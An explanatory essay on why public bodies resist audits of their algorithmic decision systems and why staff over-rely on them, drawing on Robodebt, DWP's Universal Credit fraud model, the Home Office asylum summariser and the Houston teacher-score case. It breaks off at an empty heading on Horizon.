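# Why organisations resist review of their algorithmic decision systems, and why people over-rely on them

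## What are algorithmic decision systems, and what does it mean to review or rely on one?

An algorithmic decision system is software whose score, ranking, flag or decision determines or informs what happens to a person or a case. Benefits agencies use such systems to select claims to check, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, hospitals to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse, and companies to sort job applications. Two problems recur in research on these systems. Organisations that use them often resist having them examined, and their staff often follow the output when it is wrong or reject it when it is right.

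### From fixed rules to language models

The simplest algorithmic decision systems apply a rule that somebody wrote down in advance. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the federal government ran in the second half of the 2010s, took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported and calculated a debt from the difference. Anyone can repeat this calculation by hand and see the problem with it. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing.

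A machine-learned system has no such rule for anyone to read off. Its developers feed a program past cases with known outcomes, and the program works out which features of a case go together with which outcome. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind on requests for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can ask for to cover costs before their first regular benefit payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, the model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests, and its output is a probability that a new request is fraudulent. A DWP employee then examines the high-risk requests and approves or declines each one. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. The model's direct yield is small by comparison: staff rejected around 7,000 of the requests it flagged over three years, which saved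 less than £5 million, by the figures in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

Other systems produce text. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses GPT-4, a large language model, to condense transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the official who will decide the claim. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Norris (2026) described the tool as an aid to casework that officials cannot use to decide a claim. The summary still informs the decision, because an official who uses the tool to save reading time has less reason to go back to the transcript and may never learn of a fact the summary left out. In the pilot, 9% of the summaries were so inaccurate or incomplete that the evaluators excluded them, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum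 decisions under fire*. Technical specialists had read every summary for accuracy, as a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* explains.

### Who is involved

The vendor builds the system, and the deploying organisation uses it on real cases. The operator, such as a caseworker, judge or doctor, sees the output and decides or signs off the case. The person the decision is about usually sees none of this.

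One organisation can fill two of these roles. DWP lists no outside party for its advances model, so it is its own vendor. Several organisations can also share a role. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the asylum tool's language model comes from OpenAI and runs on Microsoft's Azure platform. The Home Office built the tool using that model and platform and deploys it, and its asylum officials are the operators.

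The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators, reports that developers usually know more about a system's workings than the organisation that uses it, and that the organisation knows more than the public or the regulator. The operator, however, knows the particular case better than any of them. Both British systems use that knowledge by keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve, or can change, the system's output before it takes effect. DWP calls the human decision its "ultimate safeguard".

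### Reviewing a case and reviewing a system

Whether that safeguard is enough depends on the kind of fault being sought. In a case review, the operator, an appeal body or a court checks one decision. In a system review, internal staff, an outside auditor, a regulator or an inquiry examines how the system performs over many cases. An audit is a system review that uses stated criteria and reports a result. Many people use the word more loosely, including the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which applies it to any assessment of a system. The Forum adds that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can offer only advice and no assurance.

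An imagined benefits agency illustrates the difference between the two kinds of review. The agency handles 100,000 claims a year, and 10,000 of them contain an error that would lead it to pay the wrong amount. Software scores every claim for the risk of such an error and flags the 20,000 with the highest scores. Twenty caseworkers each take 1,000 of the flagged claims. They see the score and the claimant's documents, then decide whether to pay the claim as it stands, correct it or refuse it. The other 80,000 claims get only a brief look before payment.

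| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 76,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. Thirty in a hundred flagged claims contain an error, three times the rate among all claims, and DWP reports about the same advantage for its fraud model over a random sample. Civil Service World's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns* gives a 9.7% overpayment rate for Universal Credit in 2024–25, which is close to the example's overall error rate of 10%, although the 9.7% is a share of money, not of claims.

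If a caseworker never makes a mistake, she corrects the 300 of her 1,000 flagged claims that contain an error and clears the other 700. A supervisor who rereads all her files will find that every decision is sound.

Suppose, though, that 30,000 of the agency's claims come from people over 45 and 70,000 from younger people, that errors are equally common in both groups, and that the software flags 10,000 claims from each. Of these flagged claims, 2,000 from the older group and 4,000 from the younger group contain an error. This means that 8,000 of the 27,000 older people with correct claims, or about 30%, had to go through a check, compared with 6,000 of the 63,000 younger people, or under 10%. An older person with a correct claim is three times as likely to be flagged, but none of the thousand files shows this. The caseworker might notice that half her pile comes from older people, but to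 know that half is too many, she would need to know who made the other 80,000 claims, which she never sees. Those claims also include the 4,000 errors that the software missed, which the agency can estimate only if it properly checks a sample of the unflagged claims.

Something similar happened at DWP, where staff do not see a risk score and do not know which referrals come from the model, because the department mixes in a randomly chosen control group. This is a sensible guard against bias, but it also prevents individual employees from spotting patterns in the model's referrals. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared a year of requests and found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff refused the two groups' referred requests at equal rates. The model also referred some age groups more often, and those referrals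 were less often correct. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* identifies the older claimants affected as those aged 45 and above, and notes that over-referral made people more likely to have to produce extra evidence.

DWP judged the concerns minimal, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. In its favour, the median delay for referred requests that staff then approved was one day. But age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its equality questions. Outsiders can check such a system only in part. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which looks after the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reports that DWP's evidence satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, but the material was classified and the authority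 could publish almost none of it. This finding is consistent with the higher referral rate, because a model can refer foreign nationals more often without using nationality as an input if other details of a claim correlate with nationality.

Reviewers can find a system's faults by inspecting its algorithms as well as by examining totals. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel comparison site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. A customer looking at one list of hotels was unlikely to discover this.

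### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Reliance concerns what people do with a system's output. The standard vocabulary comes from *Humans and Automation* (1997), in which the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley distinguish four ways people deal with automation. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, which is a good reason not to treat either as merely the operator's failing.

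The scheme grew out of research on settings such as aviation, and it needs some adjustment for an office. A pilot can disengage the autopilot, but the agency's caseworkers cannot switch off the scoring. They can only override it, by making a decision that departs from the system's output. In this setting, over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both as far as the available information allows, which is harder to measure than it may seem from this definition.

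False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. The imagined agency has this problem even though its software is fairly good, since seven in ten of the claims it flags are correct. A caseworker who has just cleared fourteen of twenty flagged claims may well expect the next one to be correct too, and approve one of the 6,000 that are not.

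Researchers use several terms for over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available evidence, even evidence that contradicts it. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when the caseworker refuses a correct claim because its score is high, although the payslips in the file are in order. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she pays an unflagged claim whose file plainly shows an undeclared job. Complacency is slack monitoring of a system that the operator takes to be reliable. In a well-known example from 1995, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew failed to intervene as the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Complacency concerns attention and automation bias concerns the weighing of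 evidence, but they overlap so much that some researchers want to merge the two concepts.

Selective adherence means following a system's advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. In any single case, it can look like automation bias. But a caseworker who acts on high scores for claimants he already distrusts, and overrides them for everyone else, is acting on his own beliefs rather than deferring to the software.

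### What automation leaves to people

Fourteen years before Parasuraman and Riley wrote of abuse, the psychologist Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how the operator ends up with a bad job. She wrote about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave the operator to monitor the automation and do the tasks they could not work out how to automate. But experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but Bainbridge notes that this "raises the question of who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down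 numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also loses the skills needed to step in, through lack of practice.

Even an attentive operator faces a further difficulty, because the organisation installed the computer to do the job better than the operator can, and then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its steps and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how reliable that verdict is. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

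This argument is built on other people's studies, and it only partly applies to a benefits office. Unlike an operator watching a dial, a caseworker has time, a file, and perhaps a letter or a phone call that the software never processed, so "impossible" is too strong for a single claim. It seems about right for the system as a whole, because she sees one file at a time and cannot tell whether the scores have gone wrong for a whole class of people. Errors are also harder for her to spot than for a plant operator, because a wrongly refused claim looks on paper much like a rightly refused one, while a process out of control usually shows up somewhere in the readings.

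In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take Bainbridge's word "irony" to mean a solution that worsens the problem it should reduce. A human check would be an irony in this sense if it gave an organisation a reason not to examine the system itself. Organisations already seem to resist such examination. When the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum consulted industry and academia, it heard that auditors often lack access to systems, partly because the organisations that have them are reluctant to co-operate.

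Resistance to review and over-reliance also make each other worse. DWP counts a referral as correct when a human decision maker then refuses the payment, which is reasonable where staff do not know what the model predicted. In the imagined agency, they do know. Suppose its caseworkers, swayed by the scores, wrongly refuse 2,000 of the 14,000 correct claims that the software flagged, and catch all 6,000 real errors. The agency's records will show 8,000 confirmed errors among 20,000 flags, a success rate of 40% when the true rate is 30%. The software looks more accurate than it is because staff followed it when it was wrong, and only a review that checks those refusals afresh would reveal this. Without such a review, caseworkers cannot learn which scores to distrust. Mistakes may go unnoticed if the organisation relies on caseworkers to catch them while caseworkers assume the organisation has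 tested the software.

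## Why do organisations resist review of the systems they use?

Some organisations refuse an audit because they suspect that their system is faulty, and others because they promised too much. The psychologist Donald Campbell described the second problem in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), a paper about American social programmes. Politicians and officials tend to advocate a reform as though it were certain to succeed. Most reforms achieve less than promised, so measuring the results is likely to embarrass the person in charge.

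Campbell calls administrators "trapped" when they have committed themselves so firmly to a reform's success that they cannot risk an honest evaluation. He contrasts them with "experimental" administrators, who justify a reform by the importance of the problem, without claiming to be certain of the answer, and promise to try something else if it fails. A bad result therefore does not threaten their jobs. The head of the imagined benefits agency would be trapped if she announced that new software will halve overpayments. She could instead announce that overpayments are a serious problem, and that the agency will try the software for two years and go back to random checks if it does not help. She could then publish whatever the trial finds.

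Trapped administrators still need results to publish, and Campbell gives them mock advice on how to get favourable ones. They can collect testimonials from grateful clients, or compare people who finished a training course with people who dropped out, who would probably have done worse anyway. They can also start a programme right after an unusually bad year, because the next year will probably be better whatever they do. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 within a year, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell thinks the crackdown did some good, but that part of the fall would probably have happened without it. Similarly, a benefits agency that buys fraud software after its worst year for fraud will probably see fraud fall the next year, even if the software doesn't work.

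Campbell's evidence that administrators suppress unwelcome findings is weak, since he relies on "recurrent anecdotes", but his account of their motives is more persuasive. The data needed to judge a programme can also be used to judge the people who run it, and he expects administrators to sabotage any measurement that threatens them personally. He therefore wants evaluators to compare policies rather than judge individual administrators.

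### When knowledge creates a liability

Besides embarrassment, an organisation may face fines or damages for what a review finds. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses when people who have done harm will report themselves. In its basic model, a person who reports himself always pays a penalty, *r*. If he stays silent, the authorities investigate him with probability *p* and make him pay a larger penalty, *s*. Someone who cares only about the average cost will report himself if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*. With a 10% chance of having to pay £20 million, silence costs £2 million on average, so he will report himself if doing so costs £2 million or less. The authorities can set *r* equal to *p* × *s* without weakening deterrence, because the average penalty for the harmful act stays the same, and they save money because they need not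 investigate people who have reported themselves.

The person in this model knows what he did, but an agency whose software underpays some claimants may not know it, and can stay ignorant by not looking. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied firms that can test their own compliance with environmental rules. These firms reportedly test too rarely because they fear that others will use the findings against them. They therefore need a reason to look for violations as well as a reason to correct them. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose that the fine should depend on how much effort the firm put into investigating.

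To remedy this, some American states let firms keep self-audit documents out of court, as Pfaff and Sanchirico's later paper *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed such laws because they hide information from the public. In 1995 it adopted its own policy of dropping or reducing civil penalties for violations that a firm finds in a documented self-audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days. Stafford, in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, found evidence that this policy and the state measures improved compliance at hazardous waste facilities. But Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the violations firms disclosed were minor compared with those the agency's inspections uncovered, so firms apparently disclose violations when doing so costs them little.

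Fear of liability may discourage employers from publishing audits of their hiring software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, puts the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit can cost an employer much more, and no federal body had promised to protect employers from liability for what they published. Several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit, seen the results and then declined to publish them. These clients may have been following legal advice, although the study cannot establish their motives.

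### Why an agency might decline an audit

The imagined benefits agency can reach the same position by ordinary budgeting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its software has a serious defect. An audit costs £0.1 million and is certain to find any defect, after which the agency has to spend £5 million on repairing the software and repaying claimants. On average, then, commissioning the audit costs

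£0.1m + 0.2 × £5m = £1.1m.

If the agency does nothing, journalists or claimants' lawyers will expose a defect with probability 0.1, and the resulting scandal will cost £20 million. Doing nothing therefore costs

0.2 × 0.1 × £20m = £0.4m.

The agency declines the audit and expects to save £0.7 million.

Neither sum includes claimants' losses. There is an 18% chance that the software has a defect that nobody exposes. If such a defect costs claimants £10 million that they never get back, their expected loss is £1.8 million. Adding the agency's £0.4 million brings the total to £2.2 million, twice the cost of commissioning the audit and putting things right.

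The agency's choice depends heavily on the chance of exposure. If that chance is *q*, doing nothing costs £4 million × *q*, which passes £1.1 million when *q* passes 27.5%. The threshold moves when the other assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Chance of exposure above which the audit is cheaper for the agency |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| The audit is free | 25% |
| The agency puts the chance of a defect at 2% | 50% |
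| Repair and repayment cost £1.5m | 10% |
| Exposure costs £55m | 10% |

The agency is put off mainly by the bill for whatever the auditor finds; the auditor's fee makes little difference. If the agency already knew of a defect, it would repair it once the chance of exposure passed 25%, because the expected cost of exposure would then exceed the £5 million bill for repair and repayment. Between 25% and 27.5%, it would correct a defect it knew about but would not pay to look for one. This range is narrow here, but it widens to between 25% and 50% if the agency thinks a defect is unlikely. Pfaff and Sanchirico were concerned about this missing incentive to investigate.

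The model leaves out time, whereas a real defect keeps producing wrong decisions and its cost keeps growing. That growing cost is a reason to audit now. The model also treats the agency as a single person. In practice, the official who orders an audit may have to explain the result this year, while exposure, if it ever comes, may fall on a successor, which gives the official a reason to wait. The faults of Robodebt, and of the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, took years to come fully into the open.

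The sums also leave out the benefits of an audit. The agency's software misses 4,000 claims with errors, and a review that helped catch some of them might pay for itself. Some officials also do not reason this way, and would want to know about a defect because they do not want to withhold money from people who are owed it.

### Reputation and money already spent

Public servants rarely discuss such calculations on the record. The closest thing to an inside account is *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018). In late 2016, the researchers interviewed 27 people who built, managed or bought machine-learned systems for public bodies in five OECD countries other than the United States. The systems were used in areas including tax, policing, prisons and child protection. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were recorded only in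 notes, because public bodies often forbid audio recording and fear of bad press made the subject more sensitive. Veale and colleagues have some sympathy for that fear, remarking that journalists and academics had both developed a taste for "shock stories" about algorithms.

Organisations deal with this fear in different ways. One national police programme invited journalists in at least twice a year to see how its crime predictions worked. Its head had found it hard to interest officers in fairness, since they mostly wanted to know where they could catch someone. Most of the interviewees were also open about their software, but they had all agreed to an interview and spoke anonymously. The study is therefore much better evidence of how willing practitioners think than of why other organisations turn researchers away.

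Money already spent makes the fear worse. Somebody approved the spending, and abandoning the system means explaining why. The cost of building a system should not affect whether to examine it, because the money is gone whatever the result, but it is easier to announce that an expensive system needs improvement than that it never worked. This may be why organisations prefer reviews of how to improve a system to reviews of whether it works. The interviews do not measure how much this matters compared with the fear of liability, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

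### Trade secrets and vendor contracts

A vendor's contract can prevent an organisation from learning how the system it uses works. Between 2011 and 2015, the school district of Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly by a score from the software company SAS. The score compared the growth in their pupils' test results with the state average. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not show them to the teachers or the school district. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so.

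Secrecy was only part of the problem, because the district had also built its staffing policy on the scores. It used them to define an effective teacher, aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged its principals partly on progress towards that goal. In practice, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left each year. The district looks a lot like Campbell's trapped administrator, because an audit that discredited the scores would have discredited its staffing policy too.

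The district told teachers that correcting one teacher's score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other teachers' reports. The judge found the cost argument troubling, but was more concerned that the scores depended on one another. If one teacher's wrong score could affect everybody else's, no teacher could verify her own without the data behind all of them. The teachers' expert witness saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

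In court, the district argued that the constitutional right to due process did not allow teachers to put SAS out of business by forcing it to reveal its secrets. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but held that a public body may not use secret scores to make high-stakes decisions about people's jobs if doing so denies those people minimum due process. The remedy in that case is to drop the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district also described the score as just one factor that a hearing officer might consider. Organisations often answer critics this way, by pointing to the human who makes the decision. The judge did not believe that an officer could freely ignore the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

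The teachers' victory was narrow. They lost their claims that the scores were irrational, that the system was too vague and that it denied them equal protection. On due process, the judge only refused to rule for the district without a trial. The two sides then settled. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

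Trade secrecy made it hard to check SAS's arithmetic, but it was a weaker reason for not reviewing the system. The district did not need SAS's code to see whether teachers' ratings changed sharply from year to year, or whether teachers of certain kinds of class usually did badly, both of which the teachers had criticised. The judge distinguished between whether SAS had calculated a score correctly and whether the score measured good teaching, and a school district can investigate the second question largely with its own records. Before signing a contract, it can also insist on a right to audit.

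Other public bodies had less trouble with secrecy. *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (Veale, 2017), a shorter paper on the same interviews, reports that the 27 practitioners did not raise trade secrets as an issue. Many of their organisations had built systems themselves, or had paid consultants for their time and kept the rights. British and Dutch prison services even published the weight given to each factor in their models for predicting reoffending. These interviews took place before public bodies began to build on large language models, which they usually do not own. The Home Office can examine the asylum summaries it gets from OpenAI's model, but it did not build the model and may have little say over how the model changes.

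### Will people game the system?

Government departments often refuse to disclose how a system works because people might game it. Alexandra Sinclair, a researcher at the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, defines gaming as changing behaviour to get a better result without changing the characteristic that the algorithm is meant to measure. For example, a student who reads the marking scheme is gaming the exam if they just write the expected phrases, but not if they go on to learn the subject.

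Sinclair lists several cases in which British government departments withheld information about their systems. In 2020 the Home Office rejected an inspector's recommendation to publish as much as possible about a tool for sorting visa applications, because publication might help "unscrupulous parties". A group of disabled people in Manchester, whose members had faced repeated fraud investigations, asked DWP which factors its matching system used, and DWP disclosed none. The Home Office gave the Public Law Project some of the criteria in its model for identifying sham marriages but withheld the rest.

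Whether disclosure does harm depends on the criteria disclosed. Sinclair points out that people cannot change their ethnicity or nationality to suit an algorithm, and that few applicants will invent a degree if the employer checks. An algorithm is easiest to manipulate when it relies on facts that people report about themselves and nobody verifies. Even then, an organisation can often name the factors and keep their weights secret, as banks do with credit scores. Suppose the imagined agency's software gives higher scores to people who report irregular working hours. If the agency publishes this and doesn't check the hours claimants report, dishonest claimants will report regular ones. Publication would help them little if the agency took the hours from payroll records instead.

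However, the argument about fixed characteristics does not hold for criminal gangs, which can choose whom to send even though no member can change her nationality. A contractor for a city police force told Veale and colleagues of a worry that gangs would put nine people through an application process, accept their arrests, and learn from the tenth how to get a passport reliably. Fixed characteristics offer no protection against this, and secrecy offers little, because the gang learns the rules by trial and error.

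Veale found that most concern about gaming was pre-emptive rather than based on experience with deployed systems. The best example of a system failing when people may have reacted to it is a crime-prediction project in a large city. Its predictions became much less accurate during the first four weeks of the trial, as police patrols acted on them. The project's lead blamed crime moving elsewhere, but it was unclear whether offenders were adapting or the police had dealt with the easiest crimes first. The team added data on where it had sent officers and updated the model every two to three weeks, and accuracy began to recover at the third update. If offenders did adapt, it was probably because they saw more police in the street, which did not require reading the code.

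Some organisations also keep information from their own staff. The head of analytics at one tax agency would not give tax inspectors the risk indicators for individual businesses, because the inspectors might follow their own idea of how the model worked instead of its actual output. The agency could test the output for bias, but not the inspectors' guesses. This concern is reasonable, but inspectors who do not know why the system selected a business are less able to notice when it did so for a bad reason.

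Where there is a real risk that people will game a system, an organisation can justify withholding some details from those who might exploit them, but not from an auditor, who is not subject to the system's decisions.

### Staff, records and cost

Many organisations would struggle to review their systems even if they wanted to, because they have lost track of them. Veale and colleagues could not find a body with a reliable list of projects, and the registers that central agencies shared with them sometimes bore little resemblance to what was happening in practice. More recently, *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) cited a Public Law Project register showing that the British government had used at least 55 automated systems, and added that many of these are not well understood.

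Expertise is also scarce. One tax official worried that a large supplier was selling ready-made models to a poorer European country that seemed unwilling to hire people who could understand or adapt them. Even in well-staffed organisations, the people who collect the data may not know who uses it. A regional police force had very few reports of human trafficking until a tip led officers to investigate car washes. Its model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. The modeller understood the error but found it hard to explain to superiors. An outside reviewer who looked only at the code would have missed the problem, because it came from how the data was collected.

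A shortage of staff explains why an organisation has not reviewed its own system, but it is a poor explanation for refusing an offer of outside review, although outside reviewers do need time from the few employees who can answer their questions. In the worked example, the audit fee is only £0.1 million of the £1.1 million, so an agency that says it cannot afford an audit may really be worried about repayments. The fee can still be a fair objection when the stakes are low. DWP's advances model saved less than £5 million in three years, and a full audit every few months would use up a noticeable part of that. A yearly check on a random sample would be a more sensible demand.

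### When managers believe that the system works

Managers may also decline a review because they sincerely think the system is right, sometimes after misunderstanding a number. A police modeller in Veale and colleagues' study had built a system to predict road accidents from 40 million records. Very few of these records involved a crash, so the system appeared almost 100% accurate, which delighted senior managers. Its precision was only 20%, meaning that one in five of its accident predictions was correct. The modeller found that managers understood a statement such as "a one in five chance of an accident here tomorrow" much better than a statistic.

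The imagined agency's figures can mislead in the same way. Its software classifies 82,000 of 100,000 claims correctly: 6,000 flagged claims with errors and 76,000 unflagged claims without. A program that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would classify 90,000 correctly. A manager who looks only at accuracy could be proud of a useless system or ashamed of a helpful one. The agency's records may also make her more confident, because a wrongful refusal is counted as a success when the caseworker defers to the score.

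A manager may refuse an audit because she is confident in the system or because she fears liability. If she believes there is only a 2% chance of a defect, she has little reason to pay for an audit, as the table shows, and she may never think about lawsuits. One way to tell the two motives apart is to offer her a free audit and promise to keep the report private. If she is sure of the system, she has little to lose beyond some staff time, so a refusal would suggest that she is worried about what the auditor might find or does not trust the auditor.

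Veale warns that assuming officials are generally credulous is often unjustified and likely to offend the people whose co-operation researchers need. Two of the tax agencies he studied had the skills to build neural networks but often chose simpler models, largely because colleagues were more willing to accept a system when they could follow its logic. These organisations valued scrutiny from inside that helped to get the system adopted, but outsiders had less to offer them in return.

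### What confidential review can solve

Privacy is among the better reasons for limiting a review. Benefit files contain details of people's health, income and families. A reviewer who wants to test for discrimination may also need to know claimants' ethnicity or disabilities, which the agency may not have recorded, and collecting this information creates a new privacy risk. But a reviewer can work on the agency's premises, using records with the names removed, and publish only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. Somebody who knows a claimant well might still recognise an unusual file, so the reviewer also needs to be legally bound to confidentiality.

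For fraud and border systems, a regulator or inspector with security clearance can examine the full model and publish its error rates without releasing the weights. The Independent Monitoring Authority's look at DWP's advances model came close to this. But the authority could publish almost none of the evidence, so readers have to take its conclusion on trust, which is the main drawback of this approach. Publishing the questions asked, the tests used and the sample size would help, and would give fraudsters very little information.

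Vendors can reasonably require an expert to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing their code. This works only if the expert gets everything needed to repeat the calculation, which the Houston expert evidently did not. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose that British courts should be able to draw on algorithmic audits as part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to be open with a court reviewing their decisions. They also want impact assessments before government deploys or buys a system.

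Organisations also have less reason to resist a review before launch, when nobody is owed any money and fewer people have staked their reputations on the result. If the imagined agency could repair a defect at that stage for £1 million, an audit would cost it £0.3 million on average, less than the £0.4 million it can expect to lose by going ahead without one. It would then choose the audit out of self-interest alone.

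The liability problem is harder to solve with confidentiality after launch, because keeping the report from claimants would protect the agency at the expense of the people it owes. Lawmakers could follow the American environmental policy and reduce penalties for organisations that look for defects, disclose them and correct them promptly. This would not help in the worked example, because the £5 million is all repairs and repayments, with no penalties to reduce. A finance ministry could instead pay the claimants from a central fund, so that finding a mistake no longer reduced the agency's own budget. The agency would then have one less reason to avoid looking for mistakes, though it might also take less care to prevent them.

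Organisations are right to fear a bad audit. Suppose auditors examine 100 agencies like the imagined one and correctly identify the 20 defective systems, but also condemn one in ten of the 80 sound ones. Eight of their 28 adverse reports will be wrong, and each could cause a scandal. Auditors can also be too lenient. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution that found false data in the reports of third-party auditors as well as regulated firms. An agency can fairly ask for published criteria, a competent auditor and a chance to correct factual errors before the report comes out. If it also chooses the auditor and decides whether anyone sees the result, the audit may be little better than one of Campbell's grateful testimonials.

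## How has resistance to review played out in known cases?

The officials behind Australia's Robodebt scheme let reviewers in, as did the British Post Office when people began to question Horizon, its accounting software. Both then kept the reviewers away from the main fault or dismissed them when they got close to it. WISeR, an American programme that uses AI to check requests for medical treatment, is a milder case and still unfolding. It is harder to tell whether the agency in charge is resisting review or is just slow.

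### Robodebt

Robodebt averaged people's yearly income across fortnights, which produced false debts and was unlawful. Australian law tied a benefit to what a person actually earned in each fortnight, which an average cannot prove. People who received a notice had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips several years old. The government wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

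Some officials saw the danger of Robodebt before it launched. Human Services ran the scheme, and Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that an assistant director in the Human Services compliance branch had reservations in 2014, when Robodebt was only a proposal, because nobody had tested it. Lawyers at Social Services advised the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Both warnings would have been easy to act on then, because nobody had yet received a notice. Other public servants said they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the service.

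The automated version went live in 2016, and newspapers soon ran many stories about wrong debts. Early in 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began a review of the system. The legality of averaging came up during the review, and a deputy secretary at Social Services misled the Ombudsman. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that this was corrupt conduct, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The Ombudsman's report dealt mainly with how the department treated people and explained their debts to them. The scheme kept running afterwards, and the government could cite the report as proof of independent review.

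A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, later criticised the Ombudsman as well as the departments. Neither department had given a satisfactory answer on legality, so the commission wrote that the Ombudsman should have seriously considered taking advice from the government's own solicitor, or at least formally recommended that Human Services get an outside opinion (quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). This criticism seems fair, because an auditor who accepts the organisation's account of the law leaves the most important part of the audit to the organisation.

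The departments did seek opinions of their own. According to Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the legal team at Social Services asked in September 2017 for advice to justify averaging, when others were questioning whether it was lawful. Advice sought to justify a practice is of little use for finding out whether it is legal. Human Services also paid the consultancy PwC to review the scheme in 2017, but PwC never delivered a final report.

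From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts that rested on income averaging alone. The department accepted these decisions and corrected the debts in question, but went on averaging other people's income. It did not appeal, though it could have obtained a ruling that settled the matter for everyone. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so someone with the same kind of debt had no easy way to learn that others had won.

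Test cases in the Federal Court ended this arrangement in 2019, because the government could not win them by cancelling one person's debt. The government did not ask the Solicitor-General, its second most senior law officer, whether averaging was lawful until it faced these cases. It then conceded, and the court declared the method unlawful. A settlement worth 1.2 billion dollars followed in 2020.

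The public learned how officials had handled the warnings only through the royal commission, which could compel evidence. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. The commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

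The anti-corruption body did not refer its findings to prosecutors, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions that people had made under compulsion during its investigation. It also found that Scott Morrison, a minister when officials designed the scheme, was not corrupt, and blamed the departments for his failure to see that their advice was misleading. If that is right, the people who kept the legal problem from reviewers also kept it from the minister, who might have stopped the scheme.

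### Horizon

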